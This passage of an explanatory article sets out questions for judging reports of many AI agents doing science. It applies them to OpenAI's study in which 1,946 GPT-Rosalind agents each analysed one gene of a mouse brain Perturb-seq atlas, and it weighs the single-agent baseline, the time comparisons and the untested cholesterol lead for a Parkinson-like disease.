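2. Did the agents have the same task or separate pieces of a job? If each had its own piece, the hardest piece shows what one agent can do, and the size of the whole job does not. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, researchers had 30 agents plan an analysis of the same bacterial experiment, with ten agents on each of three models. The agents proposed 18 different workflows. Thirty was a sample size here, so more agents would only have given a more precise measure of how much the plans varied. When a report doesn't mention how the work was arranged, its output may offer a clue, since 100 short reports suggest 100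 separate jobs.

3. Did the agents exchange anything useful? The number of messages doesn't answer this, because agents can repeat each other or pass on mistakes. Better evidence is a correct result that relied on another agent's discovery, or a fall in the success rate when agents cannot communicate. Without either, readers have no good reason to credit teamwork.

4. How many tokens did the whole effort use, and what did it cost? A larger budget can improve a result without any cooperation, and a method that works may still cost too much to use. With only the number of agents and the hours, readers can work out a maximum number of agent-hours, but not how much computing the agents did in that time.

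5. What does one agent achieve on the same budget? This comparison shows whether the work needed a group at all. *An atlas of transcription factor cooperation*, a biology study, gives an example of a careful baseline. Its researchers compared a system called ARES with a single GPT-5.5 agent on 50 findings and gave both the same initial prompt and data. However, the single agent ran only once per finding, without the loop that keeps ARES working, so equal access did not guarantee an equal budget. If a story includes no single-agent result, it may show that a group succeeded but cannot show that a group was necessary.

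6. What does the same number of independent agents achieve? This is the ordinary parallel baseline, which a team has to beat before its communication deserves the credit. If nobody ran this test, the gain could come entirely from extra attempts.

7. Who divided the task? Choosing the pieces can be the hardest part of a project, and a person who hands the agents a good plan has already done some of the work. If a report doesn't mention who did this, its result is not evidence that agents can plan such a project themselves.

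8. How did anyone verify the result? Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that checking a candidate costs almost nothing in mathematics, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory that can test 20 ideas a year gains little from having 1,000 to choose from instead of 100, unless the agents also rank them well. If a story describes no check, its number of results is only a number of outputs.

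9. How many attempts failed? One success in two attempts and one success in 10,000 can produce the same headline. Without the failures, readers know that the system can succeed but have no idea how often.

10. How long does the task take skilled people? The right task to time depends on how the work was divided. For separate pieces it is one piece, while for a chain of dependent steps it is the whole chain. For an unsolved problem, a record of serious attempts by experts can replace a time. If a report has neither, it gives readers little basis for any conclusion about difficulty.

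### Who studied the Parkinson-like disease?

On 22 October 2026 the consumer technology site Tom's Guide published *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, whose headline continues "here's what they found in 32 minutes". The count of agents came from OpenAI, which had published *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* the day before. OpenAI had worked with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, an American research institute.

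The agents analysed an existing atlas of the mouse brain, which Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*. To make such an atlas, scientists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off one gene in a cell, then measure which other genes become more or less active. This atlas covers 1,947 genes linked to disease and more than 7.7 million cells. The cells came from 74 mice, according to WATTBA's Dutch report *Bijna 2.000 AI-agents van OpenAI werken in 32 minuten een atlas* (2026).

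The count of two thousand agents is slightly inflated. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* gives the exact figure as 1,946. The agents all ran on GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for biology and medicine.

Each agent worked on one gene. It examined how the cells had reacted, searched the scientific literature and proposed an explanation. The number of genes therefore determined the number of agents, and an atlas of 500 genes would have needed about 500 agents for the same kind of work. An earlier EconoTimes article, *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes*, makes this clearer by giving both numbers in one sentence.

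The division of work also undermines the headline. *Тысячи ИИ-агентов OpenAI за 32 минуты перелопатили данные миллионов клеток мозга* (Antipov, 2026) links a rare condition, which appears to be the Parkinson-like disease, to mutations in a single gene, Dctn1. If each agent had one gene, only one of the 1,946 agents had the job of explaining what happens without Dctn1.

That agent noticed that genes that make cholesterol were more active in cells without Dctn1. Dctn1 helps neurons move substances around inside the cell. The agent suggested that neurons may make more cholesterol when they cannot distribute it properly.

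Software combined the agents' findings and looked for connections between genes only after the agents had written their reports. This step probably added something for two related genes, Tsc1 and Tsc2. Antipov reports that losing Tsc2 changed the activity of dozens of genes in the cerebellum, part of the brain, while losing Tsc1 did not have such a strong effect there. An agent that looked at only one of the genes might miss this contrast, which a reader can see by comparing both reports. The suggestion about Dctn1 did not depend on such a comparison.

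### What one agent did instead

The researchers compared the agents with a single agent. None of the ten earlier reports on other projects described such a comparison. For the largest amount of work compared, the single agent cited 11 sources and the group cited more than 700. WATTBA compares the 11 with more than 7,500 sources for all the agents, which makes the difference look about ten times larger.

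The researchers also gave biologists 20 pairs of reports without revealing which came from the group and which from the single agent. EconoTimes reports that in 60 judgements, the biologists preferred the group's version 45 times and the single agent's ten times, and had no preference in the other five. Three judgements of the same pair are not fully independent, but the margin is large enough to suggest a real difference.

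Whether using a group of agents caused the difference is less clear. A single agent that cites 11 sources has probably used far fewer tokens than a group that cites 700, and the news reports don't include token counts or costs. A fairer comparison would give one agent the same total budget and a fresh context window for every gene. Since the genes were separate jobs, that agent should write similar reports, but far more slowly. The 1,946 agents ran for at most 32 minutes each, or about 1,038 hours in total, so one agent at the same pace would need up to 43 days.

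A system with the same number of independent agents would be almost identical, because these agents already worked separately. The researchers could find out what the shared part added by comparing the individual reports with the version that software had merged.

People decided to give each agent one gene, which was easy because the experiment had switched off the genes one at a time. The result is therefore not evidence that agents could plan such a study.

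### Leads and discoveries

The researchers withheld the original paper about the atlas from the agents, then checked whether the agents could reach its conclusions. WATTBA reports that the agents recovered or refined 48 (87 per cent) of the 55 conclusions that the data could support. This is good evidence that the agents can interpret such data, but the score does not show how many of their other suggestions were wrong. It would still be 48 out of 55 if the agents had made 1,000 other suggestions and 900 of them were wrong.

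Nobody has yet confirmed the idea about cholesterol in a laboratory. Three biologists who did not know its origin gave it an average of 4.3 out of 5 as a subject for further research. This rating shows that the idea interested experts, but the researchers had picked it from a large set, so the typical suggestion may be weaker. The news reports don't give the number of suggestions the biologists thought were poor, and nobody will know how many are false leads until someone tests many more.

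A tally of processed genes would still understate the value of the idea. Tomasz Nowakowski, an independent brain researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, says that such clues sometimes exist in separate fields before anyone connects them, WATTBA reports. If experiments confirm the link, one agent will have contributed to a discovery, regardless of the nearly 2,000 others running at the time.

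### Minutes instead of months

OpenAI opens its announcement by asking whether scientists could find clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months". The months are an estimate, unlike the minutes, which were measured. *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese report from 凤凰网, points out that nobody timed a human team on the same work and that the estimate assumes people would do everything in sequence.

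The researchers allowed 15 minutes for each gene and ten minutes for each paper. At those rates, one biologist would need about 487 hours for the 1,947 genes and 1,250 hours for 7,500 papers. The total is 43 working weeks, which falls within the published range of months to a year. The table shows how long the work takes if biologists also divide it.

| Who does the work | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
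| One biologist | 43 working weeks | The researchers' assumptions |
| 1,946 biologists, one gene each | About 54 minutes | The same assumptions |
| 1,946 agents, one gene each | 32 minutes | Measured |
| One agent, running without a break | Up to 43 days | Calculated from the agents' time |

On these assumptions, the agents were less than twice as fast as the same number of biologists. Nearly all the difference between minutes and months comes from comparing many workers with one. The agents' main advantage is that a company can easily start and stop them, while no laboratory could hire 1,946 biologists for an hour. The agents may also be faster than the table implies, because the 32 minutes depend on the slowest agents and many could have finished sooner.

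The difficulty of each job is easier to judge from one gene than from the whole atlas. A biologist would need 15 minutes for the gene and about 40 minutes for its share of the papers. By METR's rule for work that splits into independent pieces, the atlas counts as roughly a one-hour task that agents did 1,946 times. This time estimate may be too short for a biologist who has to think of a new explanation, so the task could be considerably harder.

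### A better headline

The original headline implies that thousands of agents worked on one disease, and it gives the time without anything to compare it with. The article's opening sentence doesn't help, since it only remarks that it is encouraging to see AI used for the benefit of mankind. A more informative version could leave out the number of agents and give the number of genes, which describes the size of the job:

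In an AI study of mouse brains, OpenAI's agents took 32 minutes to propose explanations for how losing each of nearly 2,000 genes affects brain cells. Biologists judging blind preferred their reports to a single agent's three times out of four. The study suggests a link between cholesterol and a Parkinson-like disease, but the link hasn't been tested.
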